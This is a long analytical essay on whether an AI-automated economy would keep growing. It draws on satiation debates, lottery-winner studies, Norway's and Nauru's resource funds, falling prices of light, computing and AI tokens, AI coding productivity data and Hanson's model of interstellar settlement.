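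Davidson suggested that demand for military power and health might never run out. A country that can make weapons more cheaply may buy more of them if its rivals do the same, and Vollrath granted this point. People might also build enormous numbers of robots and AI systems to do medical research, even if they wanted nothing else from them. Vollrath could see people building such machines without end for that purpose. He said he would always want more health, but not always more butlers. He thought the demand for health might grow as life became more pleasant, since there would be more to stay alive for.

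The desire for better health is a reason for rapid growth for a while, but perhaps not for ever. At technological maturity researchers would have found every treatment worth having, so more laboratories would add nothing. Keeping people healthy after that might take few resources. Continued rapid growth would then depend on whether people wanted something else that kept using matter and energy, such as larger minds or more descendants.

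By the end of the exchange, Davidson and Vollrath disagreed mainly about how long growth could last before people had enough. Vollrath was sure that satiation would slow productivity growth at some point, but he accepted that this might happen only at a hundred or a thousand times today's level, after "decades or centuries". At 30% a year, a thousandfold rise takes only 26 years, so it would take centuries only if growth were already slow.

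His estimate of zero therefore looks too low. Davidson, in estimating the odds, defines explosive growth as income per person rising by over 30% a year for more than ten years, which is at least a 14-fold increase. Catching up with the American average would take about seven of those years. For the rest, people would have to want only a little over twice what Americans now have, which doesn't seem a remarkable amount if AI could replace people in every task. Vollrath's argument is stronger for later growth. He mentions that his daughter tripled in weight in her first year, and that at this rate she would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds by the age of 18.

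Davidson still considered a slow future possible after the exchange. His short summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), includes the possibility that people will choose to grow slowly even when AI lets them grow much faster. In the full report, he puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%, and adds that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%.

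### Wants with a ceiling and wants without one

Philosophers and economists call someone's preferences bounded if, in that person's view, there is an upper limit to how good any amount of resources could make things. Boundedness is weaker than satiation, because the person may keep approaching the limit without ever reaching it.

In the Ramsey rule, the value of consumption has a ceiling only if h is greater than 1. If h is 2 and c is future consumption as a multiple of today's, the value of consuming c is proportional to −1/c, which rises towards zero but never reaches it. Doubling consumption takes someone halfway from today's value to the ceiling, multiplying it by ten takes them 90% of the way, and multiplying it by a thousand takes them 99.9%. If h is 1, the value is the logarithm of c, so every doubling adds the same amount and there is no ceiling.

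Under the rule, a person with an h of 2 would still reinvest half of their income for ever, since even a tiny gain is worth having if it has no downside. The ceiling matters once growth brings risks or other harms. Suppose two people already consume a thousand times as much as anyone does today. Someone offers them a further billionfold increase, with some chance of falling back to today's level instead. The person with an h of 2 accepts only if that chance is no more than one in a thousand, while the person with an h of 1 accepts a chance of up to 75%.

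People with bounded preferences would therefore give up a great deal of growth for a little more safety. Each further doubling of wealth brings them so little that even small annoyances, such as a view spoiled by solar panels, could put them off expanding. The Ramsey rule leaves out these risks and annoyances, so such people would probably grow more slowly than the table shows.

Other aims have no natural limit. Someone who wants the universe to contain as many happy people as possible will value the billionth galaxy about as much as the first. The same could be true of a religious movement that wants as many worshippers as possible, or of an AI system told to calculate as many digits of pi as it can. None of them would ever have enough, so they would keep reinvesting long after most people had lost interest in having more.

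### How a minority could come to own most of what grows

Even a few such owners could eventually determine how fast the whole economy grows, because the wealth of those who reinvest most grows fastest. Suppose that people with an h of 1 own 1% of all wealth, people with an h of 4 own the other 99%, and everyone earns the same return of 69%. The first group's wealth grows by 68% a year and the second group's by 17%. After nine years the two groups own equal amounts. After eighteen years the first group owns 99% of all wealth, and the economy's growth rate has risen from under 18% to nearly 68%.

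A smaller difference in preferences would lead to the same result more slowly. If the minority had an h of 2, it would take about 27 years to catch up with the majority. If the majority were completely satisfied and reinvested only enough to replace worn-out machines, the minority would catch up in about seven years. So the average person's wants are a poor guide to an automated economy's long-run growth, even if they predict growth in the first few years quite well.

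Vollrath's remarks about Bezos fit this picture better than they fit his own conclusion. Vollrath says that someone like Bezos puts most of his income into investments that increase his wealth, and sets these aside because they aren't part of national income. But building a factory does count towards national income, even though buying shares doesn't. If a few people own most of the robots and use them to make more robots, industry will keep growing even if the owners want no more consumer goods.

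The calculation leaves out several things that have broken up great fortunes. Heirs often don't share the founder's aims, and some spend the money. Owners might also fail to find investments that pay 69% once their holdings are very large. Foundations, companies and AI systems have no heirs, though, so their aims could last much longer than one person's.

The majority might not mind at first, because its own wealth would grow about 21-fold in the eighteen years it takes the minority to gain 99% of all wealth. If it did object, it could tax the minority. To stop the minority's share from rising, the majority would have to take about three-quarters of the minority's investment income and consume the proceeds. Britain and the United States have both taxed their largest incomes at higher rates, so a government could impose such a tax if it acted before the minority was powerful enough to resist.

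## What people and states do with sudden wealth

Some people and some countries have become rich almost overnight, and their behaviour gives us some evidence of what people do once they have plenty. Lottery winners are the most useful case because their wealth comes from luck, so researchers can compare them with similar people who won less, or won later, to see what the money changed.

### How much lottery winners cut their work

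Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote found in *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption* (2001) that people earned about 11 cents less from work for every extra dollar of lottery prize money a year. They surveyed people who had played the Massachusetts lottery in the mid-1980s: 237 winners of large prizes, which were paid out over 20 years, and 259 people who had won only small sums. With the players' permission, they also obtained earnings records for the six years before and after each win.

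Some of the biggest winners kept working. The 43 people in the sample who received more than $100,000 a year got $160,000 a year on average, about nine times what they had earned in the year before they won. Six years later, a third of them still had earnings from work, compared with 70% before the win. This is a small group, though, and fewer than half of the people who received the survey replied.

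A much larger Swedish study, *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017), followed about 200,000 players of three lotteries through official registers, so almost nobody dropped out. It compared only players with the same chance of winning each prize, such as scratch-card winners who drew for a larger sum on the same television show under the same rules. A prize of one million kronor, about $140,000, was worth nearly six years of a typical Swede's disposable income. On average, winners of that much worked 1.3 fewer hours a week and earned 5.5% less. The change came almost at once and lasted at least ten years. Winners were no more likely than others to change employer or occupation.

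Americans respond more strongly. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023) used tax records for 90,731 working-age people who won at least $30,000, comparing those who had just won with those who would win in later years. The two groups' earnings moved together until the first group won, and then the first group's wages fell by about 10%.

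| Lottery players | Size of prizes | Fall in yearly earnings for each $100 won |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 1984–1988 | Median of $635,000 among large winners, paid over 20 years | about $0.55 |
| Sweden, 1986–2010 | Mostly under $1,400, but almost 1,500 above $140,000 | about $1.10 |
| United States, 1999–2016 | Median of about $44,000 per adult after tax | about $2.30 |

(The Massachusetts figure follows from the 11 cents, since $100 spread over 20 years is $5 a year.)

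Much of the gap between the two American results comes from differences in prize size and in how the studies measured the response. Nobody can cut their earnings below zero, so the largest winners give up less work per dollar won. In the national data, annual earnings fell by over $5.50 for each $100 won among people who won less than $300,000, and by less than $1 among those who won more than $1 million. When Golosov and colleagues use the same measures as the earlier American studies, they get similar results. The gap between Americans and Europeans remains, so the response to wealth seems to vary with the country as well as the sum.

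In all three studies, people used some of their wealth to have more free time, but most kept working. Few winners were like the worker in Vollrath's argument who retires at 35. But only very large prizes come close to his example, and a lottery prize doesn't change hourly pay.

### How fast they spend

Winners of large prizes seem to spend the money slowly. Golosov and colleagues estimated spending in two ways because they did not observe it directly. They first assumed that each winner spreads the prize evenly over the rest of their life, which gives the average winner about $7,500 of prize money to use each year. They then estimated winners' savings from the interest and dividends on their tax returns, which gives about $8,300 a year. The close match suggests that winners save most of the prize for later years.

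If someone expects to live for n more years, counting this one, and savings earn a real return of r, the share of the prize they can use each year is

r / (1 + r) ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

The average American winner is about 46 when they win. If they earn a 2.5% return and die at 80, they would spend about 4.2% of the prize a year under the formula, and the money would run out when they die. If they expected to live for a thousand years, they would spend 2.4% a year, and the prize would hardly shrink for centuries. How much winners save in these studies therefore depends on the length of a human life. People who had abolished ageing might save more of a windfall even if their tastes were otherwise the same.

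People spend small windfalls much faster. *MPC Heterogeneity and Household Balance Sheets* (Fagereng, Holm and Natvik, 2021) found that Norwegian lottery winners spent about half of their prize in the year they won it and about 90% within five years. Most of these prizes were under about $8,300. People who won less than $2,000 tended to spend everything within the year, while those with the largest prizes spent less than half. Older winners and those who already had money in the bank also spent more slowly. These figures count cars and furniture, which last for years, as spending, so some winners were less impatient than the figures suggest.

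After ten years of payments, people in the Massachusetts study had saved about 16% of the money they had received. Imbens and colleagues calculate that, on plausible assumptions about interest and impatience, even a person who wanted steady spending for 30 years would have saved only about 15% by then, because ten more years of payments were still to come.

These studies are strong evidence about how one person responds to wealth in an otherwise unchanged world. The winner's neighbours still go to work, the shops charge the same prices, and other people make whatever the winner buys. Economists like lotteries because these stable conditions isolate the effect of wealth. The same conditions limit the comparison with a superintelligent civilisation, in which everybody's wealth, pay and prices might change within a few years, and the newly wealthy could not all live off other people's work.

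### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

Economic growth is the closest example of nearly everyone becoming richer together. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years. He thought people would then have met their basic needs, and that a 15-hour week would satisfy their remaining desire to work.

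Income per person in both Britain and the United States has risen by a multiple within the range he forecast, but working hours have not fallen to the 15 a week he predicted. A full-time week in industry was about 48 hours when he wrote. According to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, people with jobs now work about 1,800 hours a year in the United States, 1,520 in Britain and 1,340 in Germany. Averaged over 52 weeks, that is about 35, 29 and 26 hours a week.

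Evidence from Swedish lottery winners suggests that wealth alone would not have reduced work as much as Keynes predicted. A prize that raised people's lifetime wealth by 21% reduced their after-tax earnings by about 3.6%, so each 1% of extra wealth cut earnings by about 0.17%. If that ratio held, someone eight times as rich would work about 30% less, or 34 hours a week instead of 48. This extrapolates far beyond the data, and the estimate could be wrong in either direction. People might reach a point at which they suddenly had enough, or they might keep getting used to more.

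Growth also raised wages, which gave people a reason to keep working. When an hour of work pays eight times as much, taking an hour off means giving up eight times as many goods. People also had new things to buy. Keynes's readers could not have wanted to fly on holiday or have a bad knee scanned, and as such things became normal, going without them became harder.

Keynes distinguished the needs people feel regardless of what others have from the wish to be better off than others, which he thought might have no limit. A general rise in income doesn't satisfy people who want a better house than their neighbours or a place at a selective school, because their neighbours can bid more too.

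Economists also point to unequal growth, which left many workers with less than the average gain and so with less reason to cut their hours. Institutions affect working hours too. Germany, for example, has more paid holiday and more part-time work than the United States. American lottery winners gave up more earnings for each dollar won than Swedish winners did, which makes it doubtful that Americans work long hours simply because they care little for free time.

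Part of the apparent gap comes from counting hours only while people have jobs, which misses the leisure they have gained by starting work later and spending many more years in retirement than they did in 1930. Even so, people have taken most of the gains from growth as goods and services, and rich societies with four to eight times their 1930 income show little sign that people have all they want.

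If machines did all the work, working hours could fall below Keynes's forecast without slowing growth. The desire for new goods and higher status could outlast work, and these explanations matter most for how fast a civilisation would use its resources. A society that competed over yachts would need more steel than one that competed over chess ratings.

### Why the very rich keep saving

Most people who already have far more than they could easily spend go on accumulating. *Do the Rich Save More?* (Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes, 2000) found that American households with higher lifetime incomes save a larger share of their income. Many rich people also don't draw down their wealth after they retire, which they would do if they had saved only to spend later.

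Carroll (1998) argues in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* that no theory based on future consumption, including consumption by heirs, can explain how the richest households behave. He thinks the simplest explanation is that they value wealth for its own sake, or for the power and social status that unspent wealth brings. Dynan and colleagues instead attribute the higher saving rates of richer households to precaution and the wish to leave an inheritance. Both accounts may be right, since Carroll's concerns the very richest households and theirs covers a wider range.

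People who save in case they fall ill or lose their job would have less reason to save in a much richer world that had made both harmless. People who save for their heirs might save less if they no longer expected to die. But power and status depend on what rivals own, so the desire for them could keep people accumulating at any level of wealth. If Carroll is right about the richest, having all the consumer goods they want would not stop the people most able to expand industry from doing so.

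Many of the very rich became rich by saving and investing for decades, so as a group they are unusually likely to enjoy it, and their continued accumulation doesn't show that wealth makes people accumulate. Lottery winners are a better test of what money does to ordinary people. After ten years, the 43 biggest winners in Massachusetts had each received about $1.6 million before tax, but their savings and investments averaged about $150,000. Imbens and colleagues doubt the accuracy of the largest reported savings, and the winners had little need to save because they had ten more years of payments ahead. Still, these figures don't suggest that sudden wealth made the winners want to grow their fortunes indefinitely.

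Both groups are human, so their behaviour is a limited guide to how other minds would act. Winners get tired of working, expect to grow old and compare themselves with their neighbours, but an AI system might not do any of these things. People who could edit their own minds could change how easily they became content, or remove the wish to outdo others. A future population might therefore differ from today's far more than Americans differ from Swedes, in either direction.

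### Norway and Nauru

Ministers have less reason than lottery winners to make sudden wealth last, because they may have left office before the money runs out. Each region or interest group also has reason to demand its share before others take theirs. The outcome can vary widely between countries, as Norway and Nauru show.

Oil companies found the huge Ekofisk field off Norway in 1969 and began production in 1971. The state taxed oil profits heavily and founded its own oil company in 1972, so most of the profit went to the public. At first the state did not save the money, and in the 1970s it borrowed abroad against future oil revenue. Parliament created a savings fund only in 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996, 25 years after production began.

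In 2001 Norway adopted a rule that, over time, the government should take from the fund only its expected return after inflation. The government put that return at 4% a year, then lowered its estimate to 3% in 2017. If the estimate is right, the fund never shrinks. The earlier formula gives a similar rule for a winner who expects to live for ever. By the end of 2024 the fund held about 19.7 trillion kroner ($1.7 trillion), or roughly 3.5 million kroner for each Norwegian. More than half of it had come from investment returns.

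Norway was much less restrained in extracting its oil than in spending the proceeds. In the 1970s its politicians favoured a "moderate" pace and discussed a ceiling of 90 million tonnes of oil and gas a year. At its peak in the early 2000s, production was more than double that. Both sides of the aestivation debate expect a patient civilisation to behave similarly, gathering resources quickly and consuming them slowly.

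Norway could save its oil wealth partly because it sold the oil to other countries and invested the money abroad. A whole civilisation has no foreigners to lend to, so it could not copy Norway's fund directly. To save, it would have to build something that lasts or leave resources untouched.

Nauru is a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres that once had some of the world's richest phosphate, which farmers use as fertiliser. Foreign companies and governments mined it from 1907 and long sold it below the world price. The island became independent in 1968, agreed to buy the mining business for A$21 million and took full control of it in 1970. With only a few thousand citizens, Nauru soon had one of the highest incomes per person in the world.

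Nauru also put phosphate money into trust funds, decades before Norway had a fund. Its main trust held about A$1.3 billion in 1991, well over A$100,000 for each inhabitant. By 2002 an estimated A$138 million remained. The government had bought hotels and office towers overseas, run an airline far too large for the population, and backed a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that soon closed. It also borrowed against the trust's property, and lost its Melbourne tower in 2004 when it couldn't repay. By then most of the easily mined phosphate was gone, and mining had ruined about four-fifths of the island.

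Both countries had funds, so a fund alone doesn't explain why their results differed. Norway limited how much ministers could withdraw and published what the fund owned and earned, so voters and journalists could see when a government overspent. It spread the money over thousands of companies, so no single failure could cost much. Nauru's leaders could borrow against the savings and put large sums into individual projects, with little public accounting.

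Norway also began with the advantages of an old parliament, an experienced civil service and an economy that could pay for ordinary government without oil. Nauru had to build a state while it was spending the money, after colonial powers had already removed about a third of its phosphate. But its neighbour Kiribati had similar disadvantages and did better, so being small and poor evidently doesn't make saving impossible. The British colonial administration set up a reserve fund there in 1956 with revenue from phosphate mined on the island of Banaba. The mine closed in 1979, but the fund survived and now holds more than A$1 billion.

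Three countries are too few to prove a general rule, and people remember Norway and Nauru because they are extreme. But the three cases and the lottery studies together fit a plausible pattern. Most individuals who receive a large sum spread out their spending voluntarily. Governments are more likely to do so if rules that can withstand political pressure are in place before most of the money arrives. Norway just about met this condition, because it created its fund before most of its oil revenue came in.

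An industrial explosion would leave much less time to agree on a spending rule. If an economy doubled every year, it would grow about 33 million-fold in the 25 years that Norway took to make its first deposit. Machines could draft a rule in an afternoon, but a parliament would still have to pass it, and voters would have to support it despite seeing what they could have instead. A government that waited for the new wealth to arrive before deciding how to limit its spending might therefore spend or commit most of it before any rule took effect.

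## What happens when light, computing and AI become cheap

Falling prices are a closer guide than windfalls to a civilisation in which thinking costs almost nothing, because they show how much more of a particular good people want when it gets cheaper. People can spend a lottery prize or an oil fortune on anything, so windfalls show how well they hold back in general.

Economists measure how use responds to price with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is e at every price, dividing the price by k multiplies use by k^e. Suppose a household burns 10 litres of lamp oil a year and gets 100 hours of light from each litre, then buys a lamp that gives 200 hours a litre. The new lamp halves the price of an hour's light.

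| Elasticity | Hours of light a year | Oil burned a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5 litres |
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 7.1 litres |
| 1 | 2,000 | 10 litres |
| 1.5 | 2,828 | 14.1 litres |

If the elasticity is above 1, a more efficient lamp leads the household to burn more oil. Economists call this the Jevons effect, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that better steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Better technology slows the depletion of a resource only if the elasticity is below 1.

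### Two centuries of cheaper light

Artificial light has one of the longest price records of any good. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), the economist William Nordhaus calculated how long people had to work to buy 1,000 lumen-hours, roughly the light that an ordinary household bulb gives in an hour. It took more than five hours in 1800, with tallow candles, and less than half a second by 1992, with a compact fluorescent lamp.

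Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson found in *Seven Centuries of Energy Services* (2006) that light in the United Kingdom cost less than a three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800, after inflation. Each person used about 6,500 times as much light, and the whole country about 25,000 times as much. By Nordhaus's measurements, a fluorescent lamp gives some 900 times as much light per unit of energy as a candle. So even if every British lamp had been that efficient in 2000, the country would have used nearly 30 times as much energy for lighting as in 1800.

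Lower prices were only part of the cause, because income per person also rose about 15-fold. If price alone explained the increase in use, the elasticity would be about 1.1. If people use light in proportion to their income, price explains only a 430-fold increase, and the elasticity falls to about 0.76. Without the growth in income, cheaper light might have reduced energy use instead of greatly increasing it.

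Demand for light has since become less responsive to price. In a later paper, *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (2012), Fouquet and Pearson estimate that the price elasticity rose to about 1.7 in the late nineteenth century, when gas and then electricity were opening up new uses for light. It fell quickly in the twentieth century, though total use still grew. The economist Lucas Davis argued in 2017 that efficient bulbs helped to explain why American households had begun to use less electricity per person. This suggests that people don't want much more light when it gets cheaper if their homes are already well lit, a point homes reached only after an enormous increase in use.

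The 25,000-fold increase in the use of light took two centuries, which works out to about 5% a year. The price fell by about 4% a year, and people had generations to build street lamps, night shifts and windowless offices around cheaper light. The history of lighting is good evidence that demand for something useful can grow thousands of times over before it levels off, but much weaker evidence about how quickly people respond when the price collapses in a few years.

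### Computing

The price of computing fell much faster than the price of light. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), Nordhaus estimates that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand. People kept finding new uses for computing, but the effect on energy use varied.

Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that the world's data centres did about 6.5 times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010 but used only 6% more electricity. Efficiency and use had grown almost equally fast, which puts those years close to the borderline in the lamp example. The AI boom then made use grow faster than efficiency. The International Energy Agency put data centres' electricity use at about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, roughly twice Masanet's figure for 2018, and expected it to more than double again by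 2030. The two estimates use different methods, so the comparison is rough, but electricity use clearly went from nearly flat to rising quickly. People wanted more computing once they found a new use for it, so the eight years of nearly flat energy use had not shown that they already had all they wanted.

### A thousandfold fall in two years

Companies sell the use of AI models by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) study this market with data from Microsoft's cloud service and from OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to hundreds of models. They group models by their scores on standard tests and track the cheapest model at each level. The price of a model as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, halving roughly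 every ten weeks.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. The decline sped up after May 2024, which Du attributes to competition between suppliers. This figure seems to track token prices in general rather than the price of the cheapest model at a fixed level of performance, so the two results needn't match.

The thousandfold figure probably overstates how much cheaper equally useful AI has become. Models that anyone can download and run cost about 90% less than closed models with the same test scores, yet in late 2025 they supplied only about a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter. The tests must not measure something customers care about, such as reliability or privacy. Even a hundredfold fall would be far faster than any in the history of lighting.

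Customers used the lower prices to buy better models. The average price they paid per token hardly changed during 2025, at about $1 per million tokens sent to a model and $2 to $4 per million tokens generated. That year, the test score of the model used for the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44, on a scale where the best models scored a little over 0.7.

The number of tokens grew very quickly. OpenRouter handled more than 100 trillion in 2025, and Microsoft's service handled about that many in a single quarter. Google reported that its products processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in April 2024, 480 trillion a year later and over 1.3 quadrillion by October 2025, a rise of more than 130-fold in eighteen months. Some of that growth came from Google's decisions, such as adding AI summaries to search results, and newer models also produce more tokens per answer because they generate reasoning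 steps before replying. Token counts are therefore a better measure of how much computing is done than of how much people want from AI.

### How much of the growth comes from lower prices

Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity by comparing companies that sell access to the same downloadable model at different prices. This gives an elasticity of 1.08, or 1.11 after allowing for lasting differences between sellers and for each model's daily ups and downs. A simple comparison of prices and tokens gives 0.55, which is too low because better models cost more and also attract more use.

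The elasticity of 1.11 is weak evidence of a small Jevons effect, because the margin of error runs from about 0.7 to 1.5 and the estimate describes one seller's customers, not the whole market. If one petrol station cuts its price, it takes drivers from the station across the road, and the town may burn hardly any more petrol. OpenRouter's software also sends many requests to cheaper sellers automatically, so part of the measured response isn't a human decision. The elasticity for the whole market must be lower, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that a short-run Jevons effect is unlikely. In October 2026, *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) still took its elasticities from their paper.

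An elasticity below 1 implies that customers spend less in total as prices fall, but Menlo Ventures, a firm that invests in AI companies, estimates that businesses' spending on this kind of access rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. Both figures can probably be right, because the elasticity covers only the response to a price change over days or weeks, with the same model and much the same customers. Most of the growth in token use came from new customers, and from models that could do things no earlier model could do at any price. Cheaper tokens can't explain this growth, since the average price per token stayed flat. A firm may also need a year to redesign its work around AI, and Demirer and colleagues don't rule out a Jevons effect over such longer periods.

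Launches of new models fit this account. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, customers' use of it replaced their use of the previous version almost one for one. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models, seems to have attracted new use without taking much from its rivals.

Demand for better models also seems to level off within particular tasks. At the end of 2025 at least 90% of tokens came from models well below the best available. People used much stronger models for programming than for translation, where the models used had an average score of 0.32 and customers paid about $0.17 per million tokens sent. For many translators a better model apparently isn't worth a higher price. A civilisation could similarly have all the intelligence it wanted for most purposes while still buying as much as it could get for a few,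 such as research or defence.

### Twice as many changes from twenty times the spending

Programmers took up AI earlier and more heavily than almost any other profession, so software is the best evidence so far of what cheap AI produces. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output by the number of pull requests each engineer completed. These are proposed changes to the shared code, which colleagues normally check before accepting.

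*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer more than doubled over ten months, from 21.2 a month to 44.3. Little changed when the order went out. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising with practice. The developers don't seem to have inflated the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

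AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues' main estimate, which compares developers with their coworkers in the same month, is a 46% increase from the earlier level. Two stricter methods give increases of only 14% to 18%, and neither result is statistically significant by the usual standard, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that builds up over time. The company was also unusually well placed to benefit, because it had no limit on AI spending and a lot of new code. The gain in code from before 2022 was too small to distinguish from zero.

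Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on its main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, about 20-fold, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Spending on the tool per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold. A society that used cheap intelligence this freely could use up electricity and chips very fast while its way of life changed much more slowly.

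### From code to products

A pull request is still several steps from a product that somebody uses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measure each step for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code. They match each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compare the two about five to seven months later. The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

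| Stage of production | Output compared with developers without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases to users | 1.3 times |

The 2.8 for commits is the 180% increase that press reports often quote, while releases rose by only 30%. The first row overstates progress because AI tends to write longer code than people do for the same job. The last row leaves out agents that work alone, since they can't publish releases themselves.

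Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by weak links, the essential tasks that hold back the rest. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort, such as checking, testing and deciding what to build. The figures for autocomplete fit best with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. If output at one stage becomes A times as large and people put the same effort into the next, output there becomes

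(0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as large. Autocomplete raised lines of code to 3.3 times their earlier level. Applying the formula five times, once for each later stage, predicts 9% more releases, and the measured rise was 10%. If A were infinite, the formula would still give only 9%. On this model, a machine that did nothing but write code at infinite speed would lead to no more releases than autocomplete already has.

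Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that their model is highly simplified, but it helps explain why agents have done better than autocomplete. Agents that work alongside a programmer also help with the later stages, and they raised releases by 20%. Firms can also relieve the later stages by moving people to them. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises companies to form smaller teams and move the people this frees up to merging, releasing and maintaining software.

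Even software that is released may go unused. Developers added about 100,000 new apps to Apple's store in April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 a month before 2025. Yet each month's new apps together still received about as many ratings in their first three months as before. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Google's stores for phone apps and browser extensions show no rise in total use either.

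The extra apps may be poor, because testing and polishing still take human work. Or they may be good but compete for the same few hours of people's attention, in which case better AI programmers wouldn't help. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. Their data cover barely a year since capable agents appeared, and they leave out the software that companies write for themselves, which may provide much of the benefit.

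### When no human has to check the work

Human review is already failing to keep up with the extra volume. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from 19% to 84%.

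Open-source projects also accept a lot of AI-assisted work without review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of accepted pull requests written by people together with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that in projects at 224 organisations, people still review about 80% of changes that show no sign of AI. The rate is typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that do, though this gap disappears when contributors are weighted more equally. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate has fallen below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, so the habit of skipping review partly predates the agents.

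So far the company has had no obvious disaster. The share of changes its developers later had to undo stayed flat, and they made no more repairs than expected soon after AI-written changes. He and colleagues caution that these figures don't capture slow damage, such as code that nobody will understand well enough to alter in five years. Still, human review looks more like a policy than a fixed limit, and a firm in a hurry can drop much of it within a year.

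In the model by Demirer and colleagues, a stage stops limiting production once AI can do it without human review. If AI could do every stage, including testing and release, the small gains in the table would be a poor guide to the future. AI systems might also be the customers. A program that schedules work in a robot mine doesn't need to attract ratings, and the machines that run the mine could install it within seconds of it being finished. Software for automated industry could then improve about as fast as computing power allowed, although materials and equipment would still limit the speed of building new mines and power stations.

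Human attention would still limit how quickly people adopted new products. Someone with a thousand new apps to choose from has no more time in the evening to try them, and a family can get used to only so many changes at its school, doctor's surgery and bank each year. The delay between using cheap AI and feeling its effects could therefore almost vanish in automated industry but last for years in ordinary life.

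## Whether restraint survives competition

Some groups in a superintelligent civilisation might want to slow its industry down while others want to speed it up. In the earlier example of unequal saving, a minority that reinvested heavily would increase its share of all wealth from 1% to 99% in eighteen years unless the majority taxed it. But it may be impossible to tax settlers who have left for other stars.

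### Settlers who spend everything on speed

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a wave of settlement spreading from star to star. Each colony grows for a while and then launches ships towards new stars. Hanson assumes that settlers' aims vary or can change, and that distant colonies make their own decisions. In the model, nobody enforces claims to empty star systems, so whoever lands first keeps the system. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving, and that the wave has travelled far enough for the fastest settlers to have taken over its front.

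A group's speed depends on how long it stops as well as how fast it flies. It advances at x/T, where x is the distance covered by each hop and T is the time between landings. Suppose the stars are ten light-years apart and ships travel at half the speed of light, so each flight takes 20 years. A group whose colonies grow for 20 years before launching moves ten light-years every 40 years. If a second group has the same ships but its colonies spend an extra decade building things for their own enjoyment, it moves ten light-years every 50 years. The first group reaches stars a thousand light-years away after 4,000 years. The second reaches them a thousand years later, when they are already occupied.

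In Hanson's model, a colony launches N seeds and must launch A of them for one to survive the journey, so it founds N/A new colonies on average. If N/A were above 1, some group could launch slightly earlier with fewer seeds, still keep up its numbers and pull ahead. Competition at the front therefore pushes N/A down to 1. Each colony grows enormously and puts nearly everything it has built into seeds, but on average only one of them survives to found another colony.

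Settlers at the front would also spend almost any amount of resources on tougher ships. If the risk per light-year is constant, halving it reduces A to its square root. A trillion ordinary seeds are then worth the same as a million seeds that face half the risk, or a thousand that face a quarter of it.

These settlers would sometimes delay leaving, because while a colony's industry is growing quickly, another year at home yields many more seeds. In the two cases Hanson can solve, colonies launch only after their growth has begun to slow. He infers that people with such values would not leave the solar system in earnest until growth here had slowed too. Competition of this kind would favour rapid industrial growth at home, followed by departure.

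The first wave of colonists would leave much unused. Hanson compares it to a wildfire that burns the kindling but mostly leaves the thick trunks. Enclosing a star or extracting its matter might take too long to recover the resources used, and colonists who had fallen behind would rather chase the front than stay. Unlike Tipler's "locusts", which consume everything in their path, these settlers might leave most of the starlight. A slower wave with different aims could follow and use what remained. If it moved at less than 79% of the first wave's speed, it would have covered less than half the volume the first wave had covered at any given time, since 0.79³ is about 0.49.

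Hanson acknowledges that he has not modelled property rights or other coordination between colonies, or how selection might gradually change their preferences. His result also depends on many generations of settlers. Crossing 100,000 light-years in ten-light-year hops takes 10,000 generations, so selection has many chances to act. But Armstrong and Sandberg describe probes that fly directly to other galaxies and need only two or three generations to fill each one. Sandberg notes that internal competition might then lead to quite different strategies.

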